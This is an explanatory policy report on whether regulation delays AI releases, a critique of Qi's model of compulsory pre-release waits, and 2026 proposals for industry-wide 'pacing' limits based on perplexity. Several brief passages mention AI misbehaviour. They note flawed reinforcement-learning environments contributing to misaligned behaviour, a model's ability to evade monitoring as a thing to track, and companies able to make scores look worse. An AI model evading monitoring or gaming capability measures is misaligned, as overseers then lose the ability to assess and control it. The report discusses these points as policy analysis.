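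GovAI, a research organization, examined whether rules delay launches by comparing European and US launch dates for 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing languages.

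Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially for models that handle images, sound or video. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but its rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study period, and nobody could yet enforce them. Delays also became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any public releases in Europe, perhaps because they had learned what regulators wanted.

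These figures suggest that rules can delay a launch in one market, though they rarely delay the model ranked highest at the time. EU users waited 71 days for Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app while it ranked highest, but European software developers could use it at once. UK users never had to wait for the top model. However, GovAI measured delays from the American release date, so it could not detect a rule that made a company postpone a launch everywhere, for example to test the model for longer. A delay over personal data also does not mean that anyone spent the time testing for dangers.

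### Whether a compulsory wait makes models worse

Qi argues that governments should require a minimum quality instead of a minimum wait, because a compulsory wait would backfire. In the version of Qi's model with a compulsory wait, a firm that announces its AI model is finished must stop improving it and wait for a period Δ before release. Qi concludes that firms would finish exactly Δ earlier and release a worse AI model on the same date as before.

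Qi's own equations imply something else. The leader finishes on the date when going first pays as much as going second:

α × e^(−r(a + Δ)) × q(a) = (1 − α) × e^(−r(T + Δ)) × q(T)

As before, α is the leader's market share, r is the discount rate and q is the quality. T is the date on which a firm without a rival would finish, 2.4 months in Qi's example. A compulsory wait of length Δ postpones both firms' income equally, so it multiplies both sides of the condition by e^(−rΔ), which cancels out. The condition is therefore the same as in a race with no compulsory wait. Firms would finish at the same time as without the wait and release the same model Δ later.

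The proof does not resolve this objection. In the appendix, Qi divides both sides by the common factor and correctly observes that the original condition now applies to the finishing date, but in the next line subtracts Δ from that date without giving a reason.

The difference is large in Qi's main example, where the leader gets 70% of the market and the wait is 0.19 months, or about six days. The table uses Qi's formula for welfare, which is the value to customers minus the harm to the public.

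| | Finished (months) | Released (months) | Quality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compulsory wait | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.587 |
| With a wait, as Qi concludes | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.17 | −1.144 |
| With a wait, as the equations imply | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.576 |

In the second row, no firm would choose to be first. A leader that finished at 0.19 months would earn 0.12, while a firm that let its rival go first would earn 0.21. In the third row, the wait slightly improves welfare, but only because the models in this example do more harm than good, so postponing them helps.

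Qi adds that a wait would work if firms could keep improving their models during it, but the equations suggest that firms would announce early in that case. They could declare a model finished six days too soon, keep working on it and release it on the original date, so a wait would delay the release only if it lasted longer than the 0.38 months they would have taken anyway.

A compulsory wait could still reduce quality for reasons outside the model. A 30-day wait would require a developer to finish 30 days earlier if it wanted to launch before a fixed event, or before a foreign rival that the rule does not cover. Freezing an AI model ensures that evaluators test the version people will use, but it also prevents the developer from fixing problems they find. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra were useful largely because OpenAI changed the model after the first findings. A better rule would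 freeze the model except for safety repairs, and give evaluators time to check those repairs.

Qi's preferred minimum standard works perfectly in theory, where a regulator can measure quality exactly and ban anything below the best level. Nobody can yet do this for frontier models, and Qi acknowledges that European bodies have struggled to write the technical standards. A tax on the harm from each release would be less effective because firms would still gain by going first. In Qi's example, it delays release from 0.38 to 0.78 months and closes 54% of the welfare gap. The tax would also require someone to estimate the harm. Until anyone can measure quality or harm that well, a fixed testing window is easier to enforce.

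### Proposals for joint limits

Developers might wait more willingly if their rivals had to wait too. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatories soon passed 1,200.

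The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate pause. Dean Ball, one of them, envisioned a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* notes that they said "intense competitive pressure" made it impossible to slow down alone. This is evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure to compete, but it does not show that competition has shortened any particular test.

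By September, some AI leaders already wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

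In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that preserve the current order, though Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies stood to lose, both responded favourably. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, partly meets Karpf's objection by setting out principles for legislation as well as voluntary steps.

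A limit needs a measure, and Pachocki proposed one that month. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. Developers would adopt common limits and not go past each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

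Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and three objections. The first is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns later, in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining results but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

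Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily change its training to make the score look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

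Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These properties are closer to what people fear, but METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that they are harder to measure than perplexity. Companies under pressure to launch could easily argue that they were still below the limit.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel. Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act to give developers a narrow exemption so they could share safety practices, pay for outside evaluations and enforce coordinated delays. Pachocki's plan might need less protection because each company would adopt the limits individually, but a company could also drop them more easily.

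Hammond defers the question of China, which many American developers and policymakers think is the main difficulty. They fear that slowing down would let Chinese companies, whose downloadable models are catching up, take the lead. How strong this objection is depends on how long the delay lasts. If American developers were six months ahead, they could spend a few extra weeks on testing without losing their lead, but they would probably lose it if they paused for a year. An agreement among American companies could therefore protect more time for testing even if it could not support an indefinite halt.

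Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed shared limits that could loosen as safeguards improved. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. A developer could cross a perplexity limit months before launch, and nobody outside the company would know unless an evaluator had access to the model during training.
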